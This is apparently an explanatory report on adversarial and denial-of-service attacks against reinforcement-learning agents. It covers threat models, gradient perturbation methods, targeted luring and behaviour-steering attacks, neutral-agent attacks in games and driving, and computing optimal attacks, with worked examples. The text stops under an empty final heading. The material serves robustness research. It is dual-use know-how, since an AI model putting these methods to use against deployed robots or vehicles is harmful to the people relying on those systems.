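# Denial-of-service attacks on reinforcement-learning agents and their relation to robustness against noise

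## How a reinforcement-learning agent works and how its inputs can be disturbed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers have used it to train programs that play video games and Go, and they are testing it on robots, cars and power grids. In most current work a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and small, well-chosen changes to a neural network's inputs can cause it to make serious errors. A denial-of-service attack exploits that weakness to make the agent perform badly, without aiming for any particular behaviour. Sensors also fail without an attack, and researchers often cite tests against attackers as evidence of how an agent will cope with such failures.

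### The agent and its world

At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number called the reward and the next observation. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), illustrates this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery gauge reads either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, drive home and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery dies during a search, the robot receives a reward of −3, and somebody has to rescue it before it starts again with a full battery.

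The robot and its office form a small Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

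A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule by which the agent chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games, and for these an undiscounted sum of rewards is enough. A robot that runs indefinitely needs the discount to keep the sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10.

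Two functions measure how good a situation is. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Both satisfy a Bellman equation. For V, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a completed search brings in two cans on average. A search on a high battery leaves it high half the time and low half the time, while a search on a low battery leaves it low half the time and flat half the time. The policy is to search on high and recharge on low, with γ = 0.9. Recharging takes one step and earns nothing, so V(low) = 0.9 × V(high). Searching gives V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × (½V(high) + ½V(low)). The solution is V(high) ≈ 13.8 and V(low) ≈ 12.4. Searching on a low battery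 has a Q of about 11.3, which is lower than the 12.4 for recharging, so recharging is the better choice.

If the gauge sticks at "high", the robot keeps searching with a low battery and sometimes strands itself, and its expected return from a full battery drops from 13.8 to 8.75. If the gauge sticks at "low" and the robot acts on that reading, a fully charged robot heads for its dock at every step, never collects a can, and earns 0. The battery, the office and the policy are the same in every case. A broken wire might leave the gauge in either position, but an attacker who wanted the robot to fail would choose "low".

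### Which signals can go wrong

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Accidents can also disturb the signals an agent receives and sends. Mud on a lens and a laser pointer aimed at it both spoil a camera image. A car may steer a few degrees away from the angle its agent chose because a linkage is worn or because an intruder rewrote the command.

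The effect of a disturbance depends on which signal it changes. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates altered observations from altered dynamics (changes in how the world responds to an action). A false observation leaves the true state unchanged and does harm only if it changes what the agent does. For example, a false reading does no harm if the agent would have braked anyway. Altered dynamics change the state directly, so even a single altered step affects everything that follows. The survey leaves out rewards on the ground that an agent uses the reward function only in training.

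### How large a change may be

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) limits the attacker to a perturbation set B(s), which contains every false observation that may replace the true state s. Without this limit, the attacker could substitute any observation and the problem would be trivial. The attacker picks one member of the set, ν(s), and the agent acts on it, but the next state of the environment still depends on s. In the paper's example, a car plans its route by GPS. B(s) might hold all positions within a few metres of the true one, and a policy that ignores this uncertainty can drive the car into a wall.

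For images and other long lists of numbers, researchers usually define the set by limiting a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The limit, usually written ε, is part of the attacker's budget, which may also cap the number of steps the attacker can disturb.

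An agent that plays Atari video games from the last four screens, each 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, observes 28,224 numbers. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.001, each number can change by up to 0.001, which is less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. If they all change by that much, the L2 size of the change is 0.168. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.168 could make that same change, or could change a single pixel by 0.168 and leave a visible grey dot. So the choice of norm determines what kind of disturbance a test contains, whatever its strength.

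That still leaves the attacker to find a harmful change among all the permitted ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the true input, θ is the network's weights, y is the answer the network should give, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from y. The attacker computes the gradient ∇ₓJ in a single backward pass through the network. The gradient shows which direction raises the loss for each input number, and the attacker moves every number by ε in that direction. For an agent, y is the action that the policy currently rates highest, so the altered image pushes the agent away from that action.

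Tiny changes can do this because they add up. If a unit in the network takes a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m, the attack shifts that sum by εmn. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the shift is about 28m, the same as moving one typical input by 28 times its range.

In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir tested the method on stored screens from an agent that was learning the tennis-like game Pong (*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*). A month later, Huang, Papernot and colleagues were the first to apply it to fully trained agents while they played (*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*). Across four Atari games and three training algorithms, an L-infinity change of 0.001 often cut the agent's score by half or more.

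The method has a limitation for denial of service because it raises the loss at the current step without accounting for how much a wrong move there will reduce the agent's reward over the rest of the episode.

### Kinds of noise

Noise is disturbance that is not designed to harm the agent. It comes in several kinds, and an agent that copes with one may fail under another.

When sensor noise is independent, the error in each reading is unrelated to the errors in the others. The average of n readings of an unchanging quantity has a typical error √n times smaller than that of a single reading, so a system that averages several readings can remove much of the noise.

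Correlated noise persists from one time step to the next. A GPS receiver among tall buildings may place a car three metres too far to the left for a whole minute, and averaging over that minute does not help. A common model is eₜ₊₁ = ρeₜ + a fresh random term, where eₜ is the error at step t. The errors are independent when ρ = 0 and turn into a slow drift as ρ approaches 1. Independent errors tend to push a vehicle to and fro, while correlated ones keep pushing it the same way. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, note that some training algorithms add time-correlated noise to explore new behaviour, because it preserves momentum better than independent noise does.

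Signals can also go missing when a sensor fails or something blocks a camera. The policy still needs an input, so the system has to substitute zeros, the last good reading, or some other value. An all-zero image may differ from the true one by far more than any ε a tester would think to set.

The environment can also change in lasting ways, such as a heavier load or a floor with less friction than the one in the simulator. The agent's observations may then all be accurate, but its actions no longer have the same effects. A set of perturbations to observations, however large, therefore does not cover such changes. Zhang and colleagues assign them to a separate model, the robust MDP, in which the adversary chooses among transition probabilities and the agent sees the true state.

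### What the attacker knows, and when the attack comes

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can manipulate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its weights. The fast gradient sign method needs white-box access to some network, because computing the gradient requires the weights.

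An attacker can also compute the changes without using the network of the victim, the trained agent under attack, by training a substitute on the same task. The attacker then feeds those changes to the victim. Huang and colleagues found that this attack weakened as the attacker knew less, but in most games it still lowered the score significantly, even when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm. They called all of these attacks black-box. In one variant, however, the attacker knew everything about the victim's design and training except its random initial weights, which makes it a grey-box attack by NIST's definitions. Papers in this area use the labels loosely, so it is worth checking what an attacker actually knew.

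Attacks also differ in timing. A test-time attack disturbs a trained agent whose policy no longer changes, while a training-time attack corrupts the experience from which the agent learns, and so damages the policy itself. In 2017, Behzadan and Munir trained a network to lose at Pong by rewarding it with the negative of the score. They then altered the screens that a second agent saw as it learned, to steer it towards the losing network's moves. The second agent's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed learner, and the agent kept losing for the rest of the experiment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) classes tampering with rewards as a training-time attack too, comparable to poisoning the data of an image classifier. Test-time attacks are the natural comparison for accidental disturbances in service, because in both cases the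 policy is already fixed when the disturbance occurs.

Researchers have some reason to treat attacks and accidents together. The perturbation set B(s) defined by Zhang and colleagues includes both GPS errors and forged positions, without distinguishing between them. Schott and colleagues recommend using white-box attacks to produce policies that also withstand unexpected changes in the environment. However, Behzadan and Munir argued in 2018 that safety and security are different problems, since an attacker who tampers with the sensors can force a collision even when the agent's policy is provably safe. Protecting an agent against accidents is therefore not enough to protect it against attackers. It is harder to settle what engineers learn about accidents by testing an agent against attackers.

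## What makes an attack a denial-of-service attack

In computer security, a denial-of-service attack stops people from using a system they have a right to use. The best-known kind floods a website with requests until real customers cannot load a page. NIST's glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* defines the term as preventing authorised access to resources or delaying time-critical operations, where "time-critical" can mean milliseconds or hours. The OPC Foundation, which publishes a communication standard for industrial machines, lists message flooding, resource exhaustion and application crashes as causes. SNIA's storage-industry dictionary entry *Denial of Service* quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 27033-1, which describes the result as a loss of availability.

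Availability is one of three properties that security engineers try to protect, along with confidentiality and integrity. Behzadan and Munir (2018) defined each for a reinforcement-learning agent. Confidentiality means keeping the agent's policy, reward function and training method secret. Integrity is the agent's ability to learn and act as its designer intended. Availability is its ability to train or act when needed, which an attacker can take away by keeping the training from converging or by stopping the agent from responding to changes in its environment.

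By these definitions, someone who tricks a delivery robot into driving at a wall violates its integrity but not its availability, because the robot still chooses an action at every step. Some researchers nevertheless call this denial of service, while others use the term more narrowly.

### Three uses of the phrase

In *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) uses "denial of service" for any attack meant simply to degrade the agent's performance. In the paper's example, an attacker makes a program that divides a company's money among investments choose badly. The company loses money and the benefit it paid for when it trained the program, even though the program keeps running and placing orders. In this outcome sense, denial of service means driving down the agent's return by any means.

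Industrial plant engineers had already broadened the term in this way. The IADC drilling lexicon's entry *Denial of Service* includes a note from a 2007 industrial control standard, under which the term can refer to loss of process function as well as loss of data communications. For example, a pump that runs at the wrong speed has lost its function even if every message reaches it on time.

Machine learning also has a partial precedent in NIST's classification, which counts corrupting training data as an attack on availability when it degrades a whole model so badly that nobody can use it. One early design sent a spam filter junk mail full of words from ordinary correspondence, so that the retrained filter blocked genuine messages. But NIST classifies altering the inputs to a finished model as an attack on integrity, and most attacks on trained agents would fall into that category.

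Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, use "denial of service" in the channel sense, to describe what happens to a signal. A denial-of-service attack on the agent's sensors denies it access to the sensor information, which may arrive late or never, for instance because someone is jamming the radio link. An integrity attack modifies that information. Huang and Zhu list the attacker's possible aims separately, and blocking a signal could serve any of them: raising the agent's accumulated cost (their equivalent of lowering its return), misleading it into learning a certain policy, or keeping its learning from converging.

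A denial-of-service attack in the exhaustion sense uses up the computing time or energy the agent needs to choose its actions. NIST calls such attacks energy-latency attacks and classes them as attacks on availability. The attacker only needs to be able to send inputs to the model, and researchers have built these attacks for image and language networks. A driving agent under such an attack might compute the right steering angle too late to keep the car on the road.

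An attack can be denial of service in only one of these senses. Making the battery gauge of the previous section's can-collecting robot always read "low" is denial of service only in the outcome sense, because the robot earns no reward even though every reading arrives on time and it decides without delay. Cutting the gauge's wire for one step while the battery is full is denial of service only in the channel sense if the robot falls back on the last reading, which was also "high", and so loses no reward.

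From here on, this report uses "denial-of-service attack" in the outcome sense unless otherwise noted. This sense fits how researchers measure attacks on agents, which is by the drop in return.

### The attacker's objective

The outcome sense has an exact form. Take an attacker whose rule ν replaces each true state s with a false observation from the perturbation set B(s). The victim's policy π stays fixed. Its expected return under attack is

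J(π, ν) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with each action drawn from π(a | ν(s)),

and the attacker looks for the rule that makes this as small as possible:

minimise J(π, ν) over all ν with ν(s) in B(s) for every state s.

The smallest value is the worst-case return. The gap between it and the undisturbed return is the most damage that any attacker with these powers can do. For attacks on actions, rewards or the environment, a different kind of rule takes the place of ν, and the objective is the same. Wu and colleagues give the defender's side of the problem, which is to choose the policy whose worst-case return is highest:

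maximise over π the minimum over δ of J(π, δ),

where δ is any permitted disturbance.

An attack can count as denial of service without driving the agent's score to the minimum. Someone who feeds random static to an agent's camera to ruin its score has the same aim as someone who computes the most harmful image, but uses a less efficient method.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) limits how often the attacker acts. Each step t of an episode has a switch bₜ, which equals 1 if the attacker alters the observation at that step and 0 if not, and the switches may sum to at most Γ. The attacker therefore has to choose when to alter observations as well as how. Without the limit, an episode of L steps allows 2ᴸ patterns of switches, which is more than a million for just 20 steps.

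Lin and colleagues also explain why an attacker has to measure success by lost reward rather than by mistakes. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label. In Pong, they altered one frame while the ball was far from the agent's paddle, and the score did not change. When they altered a frame with the ball close to the paddle, the agent moved down instead of up and missed the ball.

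Suppose an attacker can set the can-collecting robot's battery gauge to "low" or "high" at every step. When the battery is full, the worst reading is "low", which keeps the robot at its dock for a return of 0. When the battery is low, "low" sends the robot home and also leads to 0, but "high" does more harm because it makes the robot search. Half the time the robot brings in two cans, and half the time it runs flat for a penalty of 3, so each search averages −0.5. After a rescue the battery is full, and the attacker shows "low" forever. The return R from a low battery therefore satisfies R = −0.5 + 0.9 × ½R, which gives −0.91. The most harmful gauge is thus an inverted one, which a wire stuck in either position would not produce.

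### Attacks that aim at something in particular

An attacker who sells rescues might want this robot to run flat as often as possible. To do this, the attacker makes the gauge always read "high", so that the robot searches at every battery level. In the long run, the robot then strands itself once every four steps on average, but its return from a full battery is still 8.75, far above 0. The return-minimiser never strands the robot when it starts from a full battery.

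In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attack that minimises return leads the robot away from the coins, but an attacker who wants an explosion has to make it walk into the bomb. Bai and colleagues conclude that reward is too generic a measure of safety, and that tests based on it alone can overlook the behaviour that matters most.

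That argument depends on the reward function. If the penalty for rescuing the can-collecting robot were 7 instead of 3, the return-minimiser would also do best by stranding it, even from a full battery. When a designer penalises every serious accident heavily enough, minimising the return is more likely to cause the worst accident. But few reward functions cover every accident their designers would care about, so targeted tests are still useful.

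One targeted attack, the enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues, lures an agent to a state of the attacker's choice within a set number of steps. The attacker first plans as if it had full control of the agent. It samples 2,000 sequences of actions and uses a video-prediction network to estimate the screen at the end of each. It keeps the 400 sequences that end closest to the target, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. Then it alters the current screen to make the victim take the first action of the best plan. After that step, the attacker plans again from the actual new screen, because the victim may not have taken the intended action.

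To test this on five Atari games, Lin and colleagues let the agent play to some point, saved the game, and took random actions to reach a new state, which became the target. They then restored the saved game and tried to lure the agent to that state. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where several enemies move at random and the video predictions were less accurate. They measured success by how close the agent came to the target screen, so an attack could succeed without lowering the agent's score.

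RAT, a method by Bai and colleagues, targets a behaviour instead of a state. It first trains an "intention policy" to behave as the attacker wishes, using a teacher's judgements about which of two short clips looks better. A second network learns to alter the victim's observations to bring its action probabilities close to those of the intention policy. A third network gives more weight to the moments that matter most for the attack. In the main experiments, a script supplied between 1,000 and 9,000 judgements per task, all of them correct.

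In one set of eight simulated tasks, the attacker tried to make a robot arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window that it should open. RAT succeeded in 77.5% to 99% of attempts and came first in every task. In a second set of eight, where the attacker tried to make the arm move to places far from its goal, RAT came first in six. Random changes to the observations produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in at most 5.5% of attempts in each of the 16 tasks.

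The other methods in this comparison, SA-RL and PA-AD, were designed to minimise return, but Bai and colleagues retrained them to pursue the chosen behaviour. The results therefore show that RAT is usually better at producing a chosen behaviour, but they don't measure how often an attack that only minimises return would produce the same dangerous behaviour by accident.

Poisoning is harder to classify because the term is used in two ways. Nodari uses it for attacks that make an agent learn a specific policy, such as one that always invests in the attacker's companies. NIST uses it more broadly for any attack during training, whether indiscriminate or targeted. The broader usage is clearer because it separates when an attack happens from what it aims to do.

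Huang and Zhu analyze targeted attacks mathematically. Their attacker falsifies the rewards of an agent that learns its Q values by trial and error, always changing the reward for a given state and action in the same way. They prove that the learned Q values can move by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the size of the falsification. To install a chosen policy, the attacker must move the Q values far enough to make that policy's actions rank highest, so each policy requires a falsification of at least a certain size.

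When the can-collecting robot's battery is low, the value of recharging is about 1.12 higher than the value of searching. To reverse that order, an attacker must change at least one of the two values by 0.56 or more. With γ = 0.9, the theorem then implies that some reward must be wrong by at least 0.056. This is only a lower bound. Solving the robot's equations directly shows that the required error is 0.56, which is still small compared with the two cans that an average search brings in.

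The word "evasion" also has two meanings. Most authors use it for any attack that alters a trained model's inputs to make it go wrong. NIST includes both targeted and untargeted versions, and Bai and colleagues apply the term to SA-RL and PA-AD. Nodari reserves it for attacks that push an agent along a trajectory of the attacker's choice, and contrasts it with denial of service. Most authors would therefore call an attack that alters a trained agent's observations to lower its return an evasion attack, while Nodari classes it only as a denial-of-service attack.

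### Cases near the line

An attack's aim determines its type, and a recording of one attack may not reveal that aim. Suppose a robot works on a platform where almost all mistakes carry small penalties, but falling over the edge ends the episode with a huge one. An attacker trying to minimise the robot's return will steer it over the edge, which looks like an enchanting attack with the edge as its target. If the owner puts up a safety net, the first attacker will look for another way to do harm, while an attacker whose target is the edge will still steer the robot there.

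Many denial-of-service attacks include targeted steps. Lin and colleagues' other method, the strategically timed attack, alters the screen only when the agent strongly prefers one action, to make it choose its least preferred action instead. The attacker wants that particular action only because it reduces the agent's reward, so the attack as a whole is denial of service. The same is true of Behzadan and Munir's 2017 Pong experiment, in which the victim learned to copy a network trained to lose.

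An opponent in a zero-sum game gains exactly what the victim loses. A Pong player that maximises its own score also minimises the other player's, so it meets the formal definition of a denial-of-service attacker just by playing well. Behzadan and Munir treat competition between learning agents and the security of agents as separate subjects, although some problems belong to both. A sensible test is whether the agent was supposed to be able to handle what the opponent does. It is ordinary for an agent to lose to a stronger player, but losing to an otherwise weak opponent whose odd movements confuse it is a security problem, and researchers have found such opponents.

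Outside zero-sum games, harming the victim and benefiting the attacker are different aims. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier approach in which the attacking agent's reward is its own gain minus the victim's. A driver with that objective won't harm another car if the damage to its own is too great, whereas a pure denial-of-service attacker ignores its own losses.

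A security engineer would recognise a robot freezing as denial of service, while a crash looks more like a failure of integrity. Both count in the outcome sense, and the worse one is whichever lowers the return more. For the can-collecting robot, freezing at the dock lowers the return by 13.8, while stranding itself every few steps lowers it by only about 5. For a car with a heavy penalty for collisions, crashing would be worse than freezing. Many machines also stop on purpose when their sensors disagree. This keeps people safe, but an attacker who wanted the machine to do no work still succeeds.

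The glossary definition of denial of service includes delay, so an attack that makes an agent finish its task late should qualify. Whether the delay lowers the agent's return depends on the reward function. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 on completion, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The return is 0.39 if the agent finishes at step 10 and 0.05 if it finishes at step 30, so an attack that causes this delay removes most of the return. With γ = 1 and no time penalty, the return is 1 in both cases. A time limit of 25 steps would turn the same delay into complete failure. For tasks where speed matters but the reward doesn't reflect it, a tester also needs to record the completion time.

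### What the attacker can reach

Besides the attacker's objective, a threat model has to specify which signals the attacker can affect, what the attacker can do to them, and when. The table combines the lists of Behzadan and Munir, Huang and Zhu, Nodari, and Peng and colleagues.

| What the attacker interferes with | Example | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Shining a laser into a car's camera | Training and service |
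| Event labels | Hiding the message that a robot has picked up its parcel | Training and service |
| Actions | Sending a drone's motors a different command | Training and service |
| Rewards | Faking a GPS position when the reward depends on the distance to a destination | Training |
| Stored experience | Inserting false records into the memory from which an agent learns | Training |
| The environment and its dynamics | Moving obstacles on a road | Training and service |
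| Other agents | Driving a second car so that it gets in the way | Training and service |

Only some agents use event labels. Nodari's thesis concerns agents with a reward machine, a small diagram of the stages of a task and the rules for moving between them. A delivery robot's machine might have one stage for getting the parcel and another for taking it to the door. A separate component, the labelling function, detects and labels events such as "parcel picked up", and each label can move the machine to a new stage. The agent chooses its actions based on both the current stage and its observations. If the "parcel picked up" label is missing, the machine stays in the first stage, and the robot may keep looking for a parcel it already has.

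Nodari distinguishes three powers over a signal: reading it, injecting new data, and tampering with existing data. Reading alone cannot lower the victim's return, but it can help the attacker copy the victim's policy and prepare a more damaging attack. Blocking a message is a further power, and it causes denial of service in the channel sense.

Behzadan and Munir also distinguish knowledge of the agent from knowledge of its environment. An attacker who understands the rules of Pong and sees every move can predict where the ball will be and plan a series of disturbances. Even an attacker who knows the rules perfectly may be unable to plan this way if their view of the agent's moves is only occasional or noisy.

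Nodari thinks agents are usually harder to attack during training than after deployment, because organisations tend to train them on isolated systems behind firewalls and then run them on systems that are more exposed to the public. Nodari adds that this varies a great deal between organisations. The distinction between training and deployment would be less clear for agents that keep learning while in use.

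Nodari assumes an attacker who arrives after training and knows as little as possible about the victim. By then the stages of the reward machine are fixed, and discovering them would take inside knowledge. The rewards no longer matter, because the agent has stopped learning. The attack therefore targets the event labels, which drive the machine from stage to stage. Nodari chooses denial of service as the attacker's aim because it applies to the widest range of situations and requires no specialised knowledge of the victim, and because researchers who test it can also assess the agent's robustness to unforeseen environmental noise.

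### An attacker on the sidelines

The formal objective assumes that the attacker can calculate the victim's return. In practice, the owner may keep the reward function private, and an outsider may not have access to the victim's sensors either. Peng and colleagues designed an attack for someone who has neither. The attacker adds a few "neutral" agents to an environment that the victim shares with others, such as a road or a battlefield in a video game. These agents take no part in the victim's task and cannot alter its observations, actions or policy, so they can only hinder it through their own actions in the shared environment.

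Since the victim's reward is unknown, Peng and colleagues replace it with two signs of failure that an outsider can observe, damage to the victim and delay to its task, and set the weight of each by hand. The neutral agents see only part of the world at each step, so a neural network with a memory of past observations estimates how much each step contributed to the victim's failure. At the end of each episode, the attacker finds out whether the victim succeeded, and training adjusts the network until its estimates for the steps add up to that result.

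Peng and colleagues tested the attack in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a simple driving simulator, and measured how often the victims completed their task:

| Scenario | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
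| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Road junction | 72% | 28% |

Although the attackers had limited access, they controlled many of the cars in the driving scenarios. They had three of the six cars at the junction, where only one car was a victim, and three of the eight on the motorway. They also trained extensively. On the map with eight soldiers a side, two neutral agents trained for about two million episodes. An attacker with one car on a busy road and no simulator to train in would have a much harder task.

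Peng and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a commercial rival who wants cars of one brand to crash. Such a rival would value damage much more than delay. The attacker can turn the same method from denial of service into a targeted attack by changing the two weights.

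## How the most damaging attack is found

An attacker who wants the lowest possible return has to choose a false observation for every state the victim might reach. This problem has the same form as the one the victim solved in training, so the attacker can use the same algorithms. Trying every combination is impractical even in a small task. With 20 states and three permitted observations for each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

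### The attacker's own decision process

Zhang and colleagues add a perturbation set B(s) to a Markov decision process (MDP) and call the result a state-adversarial MDP. At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and shows the victim a false observation ŝ from B(s). The victim then draws its action from π(a | ŝ).

As long as the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as one more part of the environment, which reacts to each false observation with stable probabilities. The attacker then faces an MDP of its own. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false observations in B(s), and its reward is −r, the negative of the victim's. The probability of moving from s to s′ after the attacker shows ŝ is

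p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

An attacker who maximises the return in this process minimises the victim's return. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had built the same process a year earlier and also allowed the attacker other rewards. For instance, an attacker who wants to drain a machine's battery could use the energy the machine spends at each step as the reward.

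The victim's value under the worst attack satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

For each permitted false observation, the attacker works out which actions the agent would take and adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. The V(s′) on the right is the value of that next state if the attack continues. Many practical attacks instead use its value without an attack, which makes them weaker.

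To solve the equation, the attacker starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as the next guess. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 rounds.

The worst-case returns found earlier for the can-collecting robot, 0 with a full battery and −0.91 with a low one, solve this equation. With a full battery, showing "high" would give the robot 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 0 − ½ × 0.91), or about 1.59, so the attacker shows "low", which gives 0.

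In a finite task with γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution and an optimal attack always exists. The attacker does not need to randomise or remember the past, and a single rule does the most damage possible from every starting state. This depends on the victim having a fixed policy that responds only to the current observation. If the victim also remembers earlier observations, the attacker has to keep track of them too. For tasks with continuous states, these results need mild extra conditions.

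The defender has no such guarantee, since Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no memoryless policy that is best against the optimal attacker in every state. Protecting one state can reduce the value of another. In a three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack gets no reward under attack, while an agent that acts at random still gets some.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reply that such cases are rare in complex tasks. They restrict the attacker to false observations for which the best action is the same as in the true state, and prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also optimal under attack. This restriction suits faint changes to an image but not the can-collecting robot, whose best action differs between "high" and "low".

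### A trap two steps away

Suppose an agent starts in state A with three actions. The best one ends the episode with a reward of 10, the second leads to state D, and the third ends the episode with a reward of 4. At D, the right action yields 6, but an agent that misperceives D takes a wrong action and gets −10. Rewards are not discounted, and the attacker can cause any of these mistakes.

Without an attack, the three actions at A are worth 10, 6 and 4. An attacker who picks the action with the lowest of these values chooses the third, and the agent gets 4. An attacker who plans ahead works backward from D, where the worst outcome is −10. The second action at A leads to D, so under a continuing attack it is worth −10, and this attacker chooses it. The short-sighted attacker's mistake was to value that action at 6, which is correct only if the agent is not attacked at D.

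Now suppose there is no attacker, but each perception is wrong by chance with probability 0.1, and errors at A are split equally between the two wrong actions. The value of D is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10) = 4.4, and the expected return from A is

0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 4.4 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.42.

Chance leads the agent to the −10 outcome in one episode out of 200, while the planning attacker leads it there every time.

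A cruder attacker might only push the agent away from its best action, without choosing what it does instead. If the agent then takes the second action, this attacker does as much harm as the planner. If the agent takes the third, it gets 4. A cruder attack can therefore do more harm than a more careful one by luck.

### Attacks on states, actions and rewards

The same approach works when the attacker can alter more than observations. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each step into four parts: the environment sets its state, the victim receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the victim receives a reward. The attacker may alter the state, observation, action and reward in turn. The attacker's choices form one larger MDP, with a discount factor of γ^(1/4) for each part so that a full step still discounts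 by γ.

McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker can find the optimal attack in polynomial time, meaning the computing time grows only as a power of the size of the task and the victim's policy. The result also holds for victims that remember a limited stretch of the past.

One example is a grid of 100 cells, some filled with lava. The victim has 20 steps to get from the top-left corner to the goal in the bottom-right corner. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters a lava cell. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored areas, at the top right and bottom left.

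| What the attacker alters | Victim's return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| The position the victim perceives | −100 |
| The victim's true position | 0 |
| The victim's action | −160 |

Control over the actions does the most damage because the attacker can make the victim walk into lava. An attacker who falsifies the victim's position has to trick the victim's own policy into doing so, and the victim incurs five penalties instead of eight. Changing the victim's actual position only keeps it from the goal. McMahan and colleagues explain that the attacker can put the victim in lava, but the victim then walks straight out. The return of 0 implies that the victim was never penalized, presumably because penalties apply only when it steps into lava itself. A different reward rule could therefore change the ranking.

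Even a polynomial-time method is impractical when the number of states is enormous. An Atari agent observes 28,224 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. Attackers of such agents have to approximate the most damaging attack.

### Gradient attacks, one step at a time

The approximation that requires the least computation is to attack each step separately. The fast gradient sign method makes one move along the gradient. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, makes many small moves and returns to the permitted set after each. Both methods need a quantity to increase or decrease, and researchers have tried several.

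The original method, which later papers call MinBest, lowers the probability of the action that the victim currently rates highest. MinQ steers the victim towards the action with the lowest value according to the victim's own estimates of Q, like the short-sighted attacker at A. Robots often choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the torque on a joint, and for these cases Zhang and colleagues designed the maximal action difference attack, which moves the victim's action as far as possible from its normal one. Because the victim's estimate of Q can be unreliable, their Robust Sarsa attack first trains a separate estimate that stays stable under small input changes, then steers the victim towards actions with low values.

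In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested MinBest and MinQ on seven Atari games against agents trained with the standard DQN method. MinBest, the cruder attack, lowered the score more in six of the seven. In Boxing, the score fell from 96 to 53 under MinBest but only to 88 under MinQ. One possible reason, suggested by the trap example, is that the action with the lowest undisturbed value need not be the most harmful under a continuing attack. Another is that producing one particular action takes a larger change than producing any wrong one, and the permitted changes were tiny.

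Russo and Proutiere show how much more damaging an attack can be when it plans ahead. In their 6 × 6 grid, the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a corner. The optimal attack kept the agent from ever reaching the corner from most starting cells, while a version of MinBest let it get there from many.

### Attackers that learn by practice

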